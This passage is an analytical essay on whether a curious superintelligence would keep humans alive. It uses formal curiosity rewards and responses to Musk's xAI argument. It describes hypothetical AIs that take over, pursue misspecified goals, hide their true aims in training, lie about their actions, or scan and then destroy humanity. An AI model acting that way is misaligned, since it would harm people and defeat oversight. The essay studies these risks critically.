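where *B* measures how much civilisations differ from one another and *W* how much individuals differ within one. Let both equal 1. With 10,000 humans and no one else, the error is 1.0001. With eight billion humans it is almost exactly 1. With 10,000 humans and 10,000 members of one alien civilisation, it is about 0.5. Being the only example makes the first group of humans extremely valuable, but it adds almost nothing to the value of the rest.

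Economists have studied a similar problem. In the 1990s some conservationists hoped that drug companies would pay to protect wild habitats, because any species might contain the next medicine. Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, calculated how much one more species would be worth to such companies. In their model a company tests species one at a time and stops when it finds one that works. If a test costs *c*, a success earns *R*, and each species has a probability *p* of success, then adding one species to a collection of *n* is worth

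(*pR* − *c*) · (1 − *p*)^*n*

The first part is the expected profit from testing the extra species. The second is the probability that all the others fail, since otherwise the company would not need the extra one.

The paper assumed 250,000 plant species, $3,600 per test and $450 million per success. The chance that a given species would yield a success was unknown, so the economists chose the value that made one extra species worth most, about 12 in a million. The expected profit from testing the extra species is then $1,800, but there is only about a 5% chance that all the others fail and it is needed, so it is worth about $90 per search. With roughly ten searches a year, and future profits discounted at 10% a year, the total is about $9,400. An extra species is worth much less if successes are more common, only about $70 at 40 in a million. The highest value for land was about $21 per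 hectare, in western Ecuador.

Rausser and Small (2000), in *Valuing Research Leads*, objected that companies don't search at random. They use scientific knowledge to identify promising species, and one such species can save them many useless tests. The numbers above illustrate this. Suppose there is an unlimited supply of ordinary species, each with a 12-in-a-million chance of success. Finding a drug then takes about 83,000 tests on average and costs $300 million, and one more ordinary species is worth nothing. But a species with a one-in-a-thousand chance is worth about $296,000 per search, because a $3,600 test offers a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving $300 million. In their own simulation, Rausser and Small valued land in western Ecuador at up to $9,177 per hectare. Costello and Ward (2006) re-examined both estimates and concluded that drug research was unlikely to pay for much conservation.

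An AI studying humans would probably search more like Rausser and Small's companies, focusing on the most promising specimens. It would have good reason to keep the last speakers of an isolated language, or people with very unusual brains. That reason would not extend to everyone else, who would be like the ordinary species in the example.

Still, even a low value can justify keeping people if doing so takes very few resources. Suppose, using Turchin's figures, that the cube-maker has about 12 billion trillion tons of material and each person takes up ten tons. Suppose also that judging human nature from a single person would lose it a millionth of its final output, and that this loss shrinks in proportion to the number of people it studies. Each additional person would then be worth at least ten tons of cubes until the sample reached about 35 million. This is far more than a few thousand,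 which suggests that critics should not treat the smaller number as obvious.

But this calculation gives the value of examining people, not of keeping them alive. Once the AI has measurements from 35 million people, it needs to keep people alive only to answer questions it has not yet asked or to observe changes that take time.

### Questions that need a whole society

An AI could not study societies through a collection of separate individuals. It would need whole populations to learn how languages split, how rumours spread, how states form and go to war, and how technical knowledge accumulates. Chakrabarti similarly argues that although only a few people produce dramatically new ideas or works of art, the remaining billions sustain the civilisation that makes those people possible. An AI that kept only the exceptional people would not preserve the conditions that produced them.

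A population of a few thousand might not remain a good specimen of a technological species. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that Tasmanians lost several complex skills after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia, because there were too few people to learn from. Other researchers dispute this explanation. Even if they are right, a few thousand people could not run the mines, chip factories and universities of a modern economy, so an AI that wanted to study one in operation would need a far larger population.

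This is the best scientific argument for keeping large numbers of humans. But if the AI is studying societies, each society counts as one specimen, however many people live in it. With room for eight billion people, the AI could learn more about some questions by dividing them into 800,000 towns of 10,000 and varying the conditions than by leaving them in one connected world. It would have reason to keep that world whole only to study very large societies.

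The AI's arrival would also change the civilisation it wanted to study. A civilisation that knows it shares the planet with a superintelligence no longer shows how evolved minds behave on their own. The AI could still study how people respond to its presence, but it would have to hide from its subjects or raise new ones who had never heard of it to observe an undisturbed civilisation.

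## What curiosity means, and which kinds would hold on to humans

A superintelligence that valued humans only as data or specimens would have no reason to keep them once something that took fewer resources served as well. An AI that valued learning for its own sake might keep them for longer, but this would protect people only if the AI were curious and they could keep satisfying its curiosity. Since 1990, computer scientists have proposed several exact definitions of curiosity, which lead to very different behaviour.

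### Would a superintelligence be curious?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that any effective mind has to investigate things it doesn't understand, but they deny that it has to enjoy doing so. It could instead calculate the value of information, including the chance that an odd fact will turn out to be useful later. *If Anyone Builds It* compares curiosity to a pill that makes you feel delighted whenever you open a car door. The pill wouldn't help you get anywhere, and it might get in the way if you kept opening and closing the door without getting in. Similarly, the titanium-cube maker would refuse to become curious, because curiosity would lead it to spend resources on discoveries instead of cubes.

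The same page describes an AI that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to work with. It might spend a million years and one galaxy trying different cheesecakes, then fill the other galaxies with copies of the best one. This AI would explore far more than humans ever have, but it would stop permanently once the expected improvements became negligible.

This is a good argument that an AI without curiosity would not choose to acquire it, but a weaker one that an AI would lack curiosity to begin with. If exploring often led to rewards in training, an AI might come to value exploring for its own sake, as humans apparently did through evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this could happen to language models. They add that an AI rewarded early on for random exploration might develop its own desires about information, though they expect these to differ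 from human curiosity.

Developers also have a practical reason to build curiosity in. Schmidhuber (2008) argues in *Driven by Compression Progress* that an ideal problem solver would discover for itself when curiosity helps, but that a system with limited computing power and few rewards does better if it has the drive from the start. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with simulated agents in a maze of nine rooms, where the maze's only reward was for reaching the room farthest from the start. Agents that learned from this reward alone never found the room, while agents also rewarded for curiosity typically learned to reach it every time.

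Yudkowsky and Soares think even an AI that started out curious might replace the drive with a more efficient calculation. This seems likely if the AI values curiosity only as a means to other goals. But the cube-maker turns down new desires because they would lead to fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that wanted discoveries for their own sake would refuse to stop wanting them. It therefore seems possible for an AI to value curiosity as an end, and perhaps to keep doing so, although nobody knows how likely this is. What such an AI would do with humans depends on exactly what it finds rewarding.

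### Four definitions

Four cases help tell the definitions apart. A curious AI could watch a television showing only static, a human society it does not yet understand, the same society once the AI has an accurate model of it, or a machine built to produce puzzles and then reveal the answers.

**Prediction error.** Schmidhuber's earliest curious systems, in 1990, earned a reward in proportion to how wrong their predictions were:

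reward = | predicted observation − actual observation |

Burda and colleagues describe a general version, called surprisal, in which the reward is −log P, where P is the probability the agent gave to what it then saw. Suppose an AI checks every morning whether the market in a small town is open. If it gives each answer a 50% chance, it gets a reward of 1 bit whatever it sees. If it works out that the market opens every seventh day, it can predict perfectly and gets no more reward. But if the townspeople decide by tossing a coin, the AI gets 1 bit every day for as long as the town exists, even though it has nothing left to learn.

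**Information gain.** This measures how much an observation *e* changes the AI's beliefs about a set of hypotheses *h*:

reward = Σ P(*h* after *e*) · log₂ [ P(*h* after *e*) / P(*h* before *e*) ]

Mathematicians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and Schmidhuber reports using it as a curiosity reward in 1995. Suppose the AI starts out thinking that the calendar and the coin are equally likely explanations. An observation that makes it 80% confident in one of them gives it a reward of about 0.28 bits, and one that immediately makes it certain gives it 1 bit. Once it is sure about the coin, it learns nothing more about how the town works from further tosses, and the reward stops.

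The AI's initial uncertainty also limits how much reward it can expect. If it starts with a million equally likely models of a society, finding the right one gives it about 20 bits of information, and it can't expect to gain more than that however it observes the society.

**Learning progress and compression progress.** In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a system for improving its predictions. In the simplest version,

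reward = error before learning − error after learning

with both errors measured on the same observation. His later theory extends this to all the data the AI has stored. Schmidhuber treats an explanation as a way to describe data more briefly, as Newton's law of gravity does for falling apples. The AI therefore has a compressor, a program that stores its history in as few bits as it can, and earns a reward when it improves the program:

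reward = bits needed to store the history with the old compressor − bits needed with the new one

If the AI stores one bit a day for whether the market is open, 700 days take up 700 bits. A note that the market opens every seventh day, starting on the third, might take 20. Noticing the pattern would therefore save 680 bits, but only once. Schmidhuber calls data beautiful if the observer can describe it briefly, and measures how interesting it is by how fast that description is getting shorter. An observer soon runs out of patterns to find in a dark room, and static has none, so both are boring.

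**The knowledge-seeking agent.** This is an idealised agent that plans its whole life around learning. Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, introduced it in 2011 as an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely. It considers every world that a computer program could generate, gives each a starting probability, and chooses the plan with the highest value:

value of a plan = Σ P(history) · gain(history)

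The sum covers every sequence of observations that might follow from the plan, up to some future time. In the original version the gain was −log P(history), so the agent looked for observations it had thought improbable. This works if nothing in the world happens by chance, because each surprise then rules out some of the possible worlds. If some things do happen by chance, the agent may stare at a detuned television forever, as Orseau admitted in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the research institute MIRI.

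Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, corrected this by defining the agent's gain as the information it acquires about which world it is in. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two versions agree in worlds without chance. The corrected agent ignores noise and avoids traps it could never escape. For similar reasons, it would presumably hesitate to destroy a society it had not finished studying. But it would also want to know how that society responds to every kind of treatment, including treatment that destroys it, and might leave that experiment until last.

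### Noisy televisions

Rewarding prediction error works well in video games. Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, using curiosity as their only reward. In about three quarters of the Atari games, one version of the agent, which never learned from the score, still scored higher than an agent that acted at random. The agents tended to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had already seen many times. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, their rallies became so long that the emulator broke down.

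Burda and colleagues suggest that this success occurs because designers arrange games so that players who look for something new also make progress. The real world has no such designer, so the result is weak evidence that curiosity would lead to good outcomes there.

Prediction error is a flawed reward because some things can never be predicted. Even an agent with a perfect model of its surroundings would earn a reward from randomness, so it would look for the most random thing it could find. Burda and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a television to their maze, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. The agents took much longer to learn the way to the goal, though some eventually reached it consistently.

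Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, measured the problem in a simpler world, a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell shows the agent a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the left half of the grid, every cell always shows the same pattern, so the agent can learn it. In the right half, the pattern is new and random on every visit. The agent starts at the edge of the random half and takes 35,000 steps. Bhaskara and Wang then tested how well it predicted the patterns in the learnable half, and averaged the results over five runs:

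| What the agent earns a reward for | Final error in the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Learning progress, measured one step at a time | 2.94 |
| Nothing (it moves at random) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error minus estimated unavoidable error | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus true unavoidable error | 1.74 |

An agent that guessed halfway between black and white for every pixel would have an error of about 7.07, so the agent that sought out prediction errors had learned essentially nothing about the learnable half. It had stopped going there within the first few thousand steps.

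Rewarding learning progress worked much better but still did worse than random movement, because the improvement after a single step is a noisy measure of what the agent can learn in the long run. This is evidence against rewarding single-step improvement more than against rewarding learning progress in general. Schmidhuber's own 1991 system used a second network to predict long-term improvement. Bhaskara and Wang's method similarly trains a second network to estimate how much error will remain after all possible learning, and rewards only the error that learning can remove. With this reward, the agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43% for an agent moving at random.

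*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) notes that watching such a television adds nothing to the value of information, even though the prediction error stays high. The cube-maker would therefore switch it off. A superintelligence that valued prediction error as an end would keep it on, because static would give it more prediction error than humans would. If the AI could predict a person's next yes-or-no choice with 90% confidence, watching the person choose would give it about half a bit on average. One frame of static with 200 pixels would give it 200 bits.

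### The seed objection

Compression progress avoids this trap because static yields no reward. Schmidhuber proposed it as a goal for AI at the 2009 Singularity Summit, arguing that it would lead an AI to value science and art. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that an AI could achieve this goal much more effectively in another way. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, another page of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes his counterexample, a machine that generates complicated data from a simple hidden starting value, or seed, and then reveals the seed.

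Many computer programs do something similar when they need random numbers. A pseudorandom generator takes a short seed and turns it into a long sequence that looks random but is determined by the seed. Suppose a machine picks a seed of 128 bits and produces a million bits from it. The AI can't find a pattern in them, so it has to store all million. Then the machine reveals the seed. The AI can now throw the sequence away and keep only the seed and the generator's program, from which it can recreate every bit. If the program takes up 10,000 bits, the AI has saved 989,872 bits. It only needs to store the program once, so it saves 999,872 bits on the next machine of the same type.

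For comparison, suppose the AI has stored all 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text and makes a discovery about people that saves one bit per token. This remarkable insight would save 300 trillion bits. The AI could save as many by revealing about 300 million seeds. A device that revealed a thousand seeds a second would do this in three and a half days, without any humans, and could then continue at the same rate.

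The objection depends on how the AI measures the length of a description. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, considers a version that he credits to Steve Rayhawk. Suppose the AI counts only the length of a description and not the time it takes to unpack it. Once it knows the generator, it can describe the sequence as the generator's output from the seed that matches the first few hundred bits. This description is already nearly as short as the seed, so revealing the seed gains almost nothing. If the AI also counts time, but only in proportion to its logarithm, the gain is still small, roughly seven bits for a 128-bit seed.

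But an AI could not use such a description. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible seeds, and testing a billion billion every second would take roughly 11 trillion years. Looks points out that Schmidhuber designed his principle for agents with limited computing power, which can't search all the seeds. A superintelligence would also have limited computing power, so the objection seems to apply to it too.

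Another possible fix is to reward only progress that helps the AI predict new data. Revealing the thousandth seed wouldn't help it predict the next one, so it would soon lose interest in the machine. But the AI could then build a machine that used a different rule each time, and study the rules. It might learn more from some of these rules than it could from people.

Looks proposes giving different weights to different kinds of data, so that the AI gets a reward for compressing books or pictures of faces but not pseudorandom sequences. This could make people much more interesting to it. But the preference for people would then come from the weights, and developers would need to know how to give a superintelligence the values they intended, which is the problem curiosity was supposed to avoid.

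Schmidhuber's 2008 paper treats curiosity mainly as an aid to systems that also have other goals. Those goals might keep such a system from spending its time watching puzzle machines, but they would also affect what happened to humans, and a goal like making cubes would not protect humans.

### Which kinds of interest last

Anyone who hopes, as Musk does, that curiosity will protect humanity needs to say which kind they mean. The definitions differ in the four cases as follows:

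| Kind of curiosity | Static | Society not yet understood | Society once modelled | Puzzle machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | High reward that never fades | High reward | Reward only for what stays random | High reward, since the output looks like static |
| Information gain | None | High reward | Almost none | Up to 128 bits per seed, if the AI treats each seed as an open question |
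| Compression progress | None | High reward | None until something changes | Nearly a million bits per seed |
| Knowledge-seeking agent (2013) | None | High reward | Almost none | Little, if the machine picks its seeds at random |

Every kind of curiosity would give an AI some interest in a society it did not yet understand. Only curiosity that rewards prediction error could give it a permanent interest in a society it had modelled as well as possible, because people might always remain slightly unpredictable. But this kind of curiosity prefers random static to people. With the other three kinds, interest in a fixed subject is temporary, because the reward comes from learning about it, and the learning ends.

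The best reply is that human society keeps changing because people keep inventing things. Schmidhuber describes artists and scientists as people who create data with patterns that nobody has seen before, so new art could renew the AI's interest. This would be a reason to keep living people as well as records, since records contain only what people have already done.

A new song, though, earns the AI a compression reward only if it contains a pattern that the AI's model of human music does not already cover, and a superintelligence's model might cover a great deal. Schmidhuber's theory also predicts that an agent will lose interest in something when it could make progress with less effort elsewhere. To keep the AI's interest, humans would have to remain a better source of new patterns than mathematics, distant planets, other AIs and purpose-built machines.

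An AI also has to decide where to look before it knows what it will find. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask whether past progress can guide this decision. They prove that, for a program searching for ever shorter descriptions of some data, the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially as the gap since the last one grows. Experiments with three very simple types of computer showed the same trend. If the result carries over to the study of societies, a curious AI that had learned nothing new about people for a long time would have good reason to move on, even if it could not prove that nothing was left to find.

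The paper also offers some support for a longer interest in humans. A new observation can be valuable because it helps the AI compress what it already knows. A discovery about human memory, for example, might simplify the AI's account of animal brains or of its own workings. An AI might therefore keep studying people after it could predict them well, because they revealed something about other things. But it could do much of this with stored data. An AI makes compression progress by finding shorter descriptions of its history, and it can keep finding patterns in its recordings of people after the people have died.

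### What Schmidhuber expects

Schmidhuber's own forecasts are more guarded than the view *Taking the AI's Perspective* attributes to him, that AI will by default be fascinated by humans and protective of them. In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay for *Scientific American*, he predicts that life will continue to fascinate some AIs "at least as long as they don't fully understand it", but that most will care more about what robots can do in space. He expects a huge variety of AIs with partly conflicting goals to spread through the galaxy, with humans playing no significant role.

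He describes the same sequence in *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He says AIs will at first want to understand life and the civilisation that produced them. Once they do, they will lose interest, as anyone does with things they understand, and other AIs will be their most interesting sources of information. This follows from his theory, in which interest ends when learning does. He gives no date for when AIs would lose interest.

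For the period after that, Schmidhuber relies on a different argument. In *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the consulting firm BCG, he says that superintelligent AIs will be mostly interested in each other, just as politicians are mostly interested in other politicians and frogs in other frogs. He adds that people are cleverer than ants and not very interested in them, but don't set out to kill them all, and there are still far more ants than people. He hopes, in other words, that humans will be safe because they are unimportant. That may well be true of an AI that has no use for the space humans live in, but an AI that wanted the space might destroy them without considering them, as people usually do to ants when they build a house.

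## The argument that humans are too interesting to destroy

Schmidhuber expects curious AIs to lose interest in people but still hopes they will leave people alone. Elon Musk, by contrast, expects an AI that wants to understand the universe to keep people alive because it would find them interesting. He founded xAI, the developer of Grok, in 2023 with the stated mission of understanding the universe.

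### Musk's statements since 2023

Elon Musk made this argument in a Twitter discussion. Shin's *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (2023) reported his view that a smarter AI would be less likely to wipe out humanity. Scott Alexander quotes the main passages in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). Musk said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic. The best alternative he could think of was to make an AI as curious and truth-seeking as possible. He argued that it would be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", and Earth is much more interesting than Mars.

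He preferred this to programming morality into an AI because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI trained to be good could easily turn into the opposite, which programmers call the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's evil counterpart in Nintendo's games. Fortune (2024) reported a broader version of his philosophy, in which expanding "the scope and scale of consciousness" makes it easier to understand the universe.

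By 2026 Musk no longer expected humans to stay in charge. In February he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in perhaps five or six years, and that it would be foolish to assume anyone could control something so much more intelligent. In July, in The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he predicted that humans would lose control within ten years. Patel suggested that Musk was in a sense a doomer, whose best hope was that AI would keep people around because they were interesting. Musk replied that he was just trying to be realistic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* quotes Rob Bensinger's objection that people could instead call for an international ban on developing superintelligence.

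Musk repeated the argument in an October interview with his biographer, Walter Isaacson. According to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese version of the conversation, he said that a curious AI would naturally see human civilisation as a valuable example of evolution, and that a human society spreading across several planets would give it much more to study than a lifeless universe. Isaacson asked whether staying rich in information was therefore a survival strategy, and Musk agreed. He added that if the world is a simulation, whoever runs it would probably switch off dull simulations first.

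In a December interview with *Tablet* magazine, Musk gave other reasons for keeping humans. In Huxiu's Chinese version, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he says that nobody knows how robust digital minds will be, so resilient humans should remain as a last line of safety. This resembles Vinge's idea of humans as a backup system. Musk also liked a proposal he had heard years earlier at a conference in Puerto Rico, to have AI maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. An AI with that goal would care about people directly, whether or not it found them interesting. In the same interview, he put the chance of AI destroying humanity above zero, as Sina's *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026) reported.

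Musk may not regard human extinction as a complete failure. He has long warned that humanity may be a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence, like the small program that starts a computer. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he now thinks this could count as success if superintelligence spreads beyond Earth. But he told Patel that he was very pro-human and wanted people to be "along for the ride".

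### The argument in its best form

Musk gave the fullest version of this argument in February. Patel said that understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humans looked like three separate goals. Musk answered that understanding the universe included the other two. He argued that an AI can't understand the universe unless it exists and is curious, so it would want intelligence to last, grow and take many forms. He said it would also be curious about where humanity was going.

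Patel asked whether humans were really the most interesting collection of atoms. Musk replied that they were more interesting than rocks. Patel then suggested that they were less interesting than what an AI could turn them into, and asked why it wouldn't prefer robots. Musk answered that many copies of the same robot are not very interesting. He argued that destroying humanity would yield only a tiny number of extra robots or solar cells, and that the AI would lose the information associated with humanity and the chance to see how it might evolve.

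His argument therefore has four steps:

1. Developers can build a superintelligence whose main goal is to understand the universe.
2. This AI would want to know how humanity will develop.
3. If it destroyed humanity, it could never find out.
4. The few extra machines it could build would be worth less to it than that knowledge.

Musk told Patel that he was describing only probabilities, and that trying to give an AI this mission was better than not trying. The fourth step is the most useful addition to older versions of the argument, because it compares what the AI would gain by destroying people with what it would lose.

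### Rocks and better alternatives

Humans are more interesting than rocks, but a superintelligence would have other things to choose from. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from If Anyone Builds It, illustrates this with an AI that loves symmetry. This AI would have better options than protecting humans for their roughly symmetrical bodies and the many car wheels they make. It could rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical, or build factories that make symmetrical objects more efficiently.

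Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that the AI has an unusual idea of symmetry, by which humans are very symmetrical. It could still get more symmetry by cloning the most symmetrical person or engineering better ones, and it would fit in more of them by using fewer resources to house each one. They think the same is true of an AI that values truth. If it wants as many truths as possible, it can get them from random arithmetic. Even if it wants the kind of truths that people tend to express, letting people live freely is not the best way to produce them.

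Mowshowitz similarly objects that Musk, in the interview, compares humanity with trivial alternatives, when an AI that maximises something would compare humanity with the best alternative available. Mowshowitz suspects that Musk has poor intuitions about a mind that pursues one goal as far as it can, because Musk is used to treating goals as tools and rules of thumb.

### If keeping humans costs almost nothing

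These criticisms don't fully answer Musk's point about the extra robots. An AI could put almost all the matter it controls to the best use and leave a little for humans. Humans would then only have to be worth more to the AI than whatever it could make from that small amount of matter.

An AI that maximises a single quantity would still not keep them. Suppose it gets 1 point of interest from each ton of matter that supports humans, and 5 points from each ton of its favourite machine. By Turchin's estimate, all of humanity could live on about 100 billion tons, out of 12 billion trillion tons of easily available solid matter in the solar system. Keeping people would cost the AI 400 billion points, or about one part in 150 billion of the highest score it could get from that matter. The loss is tiny, but the AI gets nothing in return, so it would replace the humans with machines. Reducing the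 amount of matter that humans need would not change this. If they needed only one ton, the AI would still be 4 points better off using it for a machine. (The effort of removing people might exceed the gain, but then they would survive because they were a nuisance to remove, and not because they were interesting.)

Musk seems to have a different AI in mind, one that wants many kinds of things and not just more of the same. He told Patel that scope matters as well as scale. Suppose the AI's interest in each kind of thing grows with the square root of the matter it uses for that kind, so that four times as many robots are only twice as interesting. To maximize its total interest, the AI would divide its matter among the kinds. If it found humans only a thousandth as interesting as robots for the same amount of matter, it would still give them a millionth as much matter as it gave robots. Humanity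 needs about a hundred-billionth, so it would get enough even if the AI found it 300,000 times less interesting than robots.

This argument is a strong reply to the claim that humans would survive only if they were the most interesting thing in the universe. But it compares humans with copies of a single robot, and Mowshowitz asks why an AI that wanted variety wouldn't make its machines different from each other. The solar system has enough easily available matter for more than 100 billion projects the size of humanity, and each could be different. Humans would then survive only if they were among the 100 billion or so most interesting projects the AI could think of.

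Passing this test is much easier than being the most interesting arrangement of atoms, so critics who show that humans are not the most interesting have not shown that they would fail it. Musk hasn't shown that humans would pass, either, since a superintelligence could presumably imagine far more than 100 billion kinds of minds, societies and machines. Humans may have one advantage because the AI didn't design them. It might expect to learn more from a civilisation with its own history than from one it had made itself.

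An AI that wanted variety would also have more reason to preserve the human species than the people now alive. A small group might be enough to represent the species, and the AI might prefer groups that differed more from each other than existing humans do.

An AI could also have a mixture of goals. Suppose the titanium-cube maker has a slight wish to see what becomes of humanity, and would give up one cube in every billion to satisfy it. Sparing humanity would mean giving up only about one cube in 100 billion, so it keeps everyone alive. This is probably the best version of Musk's argument, because it doesn't require the AI to love variety or humans to be the best use of anything. Musk gave Patel a real example of similar behaviour when he pointed out that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but created protected areas for them instead.

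The argument depends on exactly what the AI wants. If it wants humanity to continue as it now exists, nothing else will satisfy that wish, and even a very weak wish is enough to keep humans alive. But if it wants only the knowledge that humanity provides, it will get that knowledge in whatever way uses the least matter. Even if eight billion people use almost no matter, a few thousand people or a simulation would use less. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with farming. Some people campaign for better conditions for hens because they care about hens, but someone who wanted only cheap eggs would have no reason to join them. Similarly, many people who protect chimpanzees care about them, so chimpanzee reserves are weak evidence of what curiosity alone would lead to.

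### A simpler universe

Musk's second and third steps depend on what counts as understanding the universe. Mowshowitz points out that if the understanding can be in any mind, not just a human one, then "where will humanity go?" is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". An AI could also make the universe easier to understand by getting rid of other complicated things.

Whether an AI that wants to understand the universe would destroy humanity depends on how it measures understanding. Suppose there are 1,000 questions about the universe, 300 of which are about what humans will do next. The AI can answer 150 of those 300 and 650 of the other 700, or 80% of the total. If it destroys humanity, the 300 questions about humans disappear, and it can answer 650 of the remaining 700, or about 93%. An AI that wanted to maximize the share of questions it could answer would prefer this outcome,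 but one that wanted to maximize the number would not, because its total would fall from 800 to 650.

Musk could reply that he means the second kind. He talks about an AI that is curious about everything and wants to see how humanity turns out, and a curious person doesn't burn down a library to reduce the number of unread books. This seems a fair reading of him, but "understand the universe" fits the first kind of AI equally well, so a developer can't tell from the phrase which of the two to build.

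Musk often tells a story about this danger. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL has to take astronauts to an alien monolith without letting them learn about it, and concludes that it should deliver them dead. Musk draws the lesson that developers must not make an AI lie. Mowshowitz thinks the story is about an AI that did what people asked for rather than what they wanted. The two readings are compatible, but Mowshowitz's is a warning about Musk's own plan, since an AI could succeed in understanding the universe in ways that nobody intended.

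### Training an AI to be curious

So far the AI has had exactly the goal that its makers chose. Alexander doubts that developers could achieve this, because many different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour during training. He imagines an AI that passes every test of curiosity. It finds lost Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the icy moons of Neptune. Its real goal could be any of the following:

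- **To know the position and nature of every atom in the solar system.** Once it is powerful enough, it might empty the solar system, because it could then be certain that it knew everything there.
- **To learn about things that already exist.** It might forbid people to have children, who would only complicate matters.
- **To observe whatever is most complex by some mathematical measure.** It might replace humans with random noise, which some formal definitions of curiosity do reward more than people.

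Musk replied to Patel that developers need better tools for looking inside an AI, so that they can trace a mistake or an attempted deception back to the part of training that caused it. He said that xAI was working on such tools and that Anthropic had done well at this. If the tools worked, they would help with any goal developers wanted to give an AI, so they are not a reason to choose curiosity over another goal.

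Musk also expects reality to keep an AI honest, because a rocket with a design error blows up no matter what its designer believes. Patel replied that an AI could be right about physics and still lie to people about what it had done. He added that Soviet and Nazi physicists made real discoveries, but nobody would have wanted them to become more and more powerful for that reason. Musk answered that scientists stuck in a system don't necessarily believe in it. That may be true of some of them, but Patel's point stands, because technical knowledge doesn't determine what someone will use it for.

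*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes how xAI instructed Grok in 2025 not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk later said it had been too eager to please and too easy to manipulate. The incident shows that a reasonable-sounding instruction can affect an AI's behaviour in ways its developer didn't expect. It is weaker evidence about what an AI would want after years of training for curiosity, since xAI had changed only the instructions that Grok received before each conversation.

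Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders than one that cares only about curiosity. An obedient AI's owner could order it to be curious, and could tell it to stop if it started dissecting people. A purely curious AI would not have to obey, and it might find insects more interesting than humans. Obedient AIs are also useful for office work, so developers can practise with them now and may later be able to ask them to help make more powerful AIs safe.

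Musk asked whose morality an AI should have, and someone could equally ask whose orders it should follow. Alexander sympathises with this worry and doesn't want AI to fix today's values for ever. But he points out that Musk would also be choosing the AI's goal for everyone else, and could not undo the choice later. Alexander also isn't convinced that moral training tends to backfire. OpenAI trained ChatGPT very hard to oppose Nazism, and he has never seen it switch to praising Hitler. If training did cause such reversals, an AI trained for curiosity might come to prefer dull moon dust to interesting cities.

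### When the AI has seen enough

Even if developers made an AI interested in people, it might not stay interested. Alexander notes that scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long a rat struggles before it drowns. An AI might likewise find human flourishing interesting for a while and then move on to human suffering, or let half of humanity flourish and use the other half as a control group. It might also want to replace humans with intelligent lizards after a thousand years.

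Musk's October interview contains the beginnings of a reply. A humanity that is settling other planets keeps changing, so the AI would always have something new to see. It also would not have to watch constantly, since it could check on people once a century and do other work in between. Humans could then hold its interest for much longer than Alexander's rats held the scientists', but only if a century of human history continued to surprise it more than whatever else it could do with the same matter.

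The AI would also have to find human history in particular surprising. Alexander suggests that the hardest thing to predict about people might be how their fingerprints form, while their food culture could be predicted from a few taste receptors. The AI might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone nutrient sludge. The example is a joke, but Musk does assume that an AI would be interested in the same aspects of human life as he is.

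Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan every human and then destroy the originals as unnecessary and inconvenient. It would use the scans to run many crude simulations and perhaps a few detailed ones, then simulate a trillion other intelligent creatures to learn what minds have in common. Eventually it would lose interest in minds and take the Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator. Musk's third step is that an AI that destroyed humanity could never find out how humanity would have developed. If Alexander is right about the scans, the AI could find out well enough by running them.

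## How much of a person can be recorded and simulated today

Alexander's prediction assumes that an AI could learn from brain scans most of what it could learn from living people. Nobody can yet make or run such a scan of a whole human brain. The possible substitutes for a living person, in rough ascending order, are texts and recordings, models that imitate behaviour, scans of the brain's structure, and working emulations built from those scans. Simulated societies come last because they need many simulated people at once.

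*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes models that only match a person's behavior from emulations, which also reproduce the brain processes that cause it. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If you asked the model about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make something up, because a diary contains far less information than the writer's brain. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

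### Models that imitate behaviour

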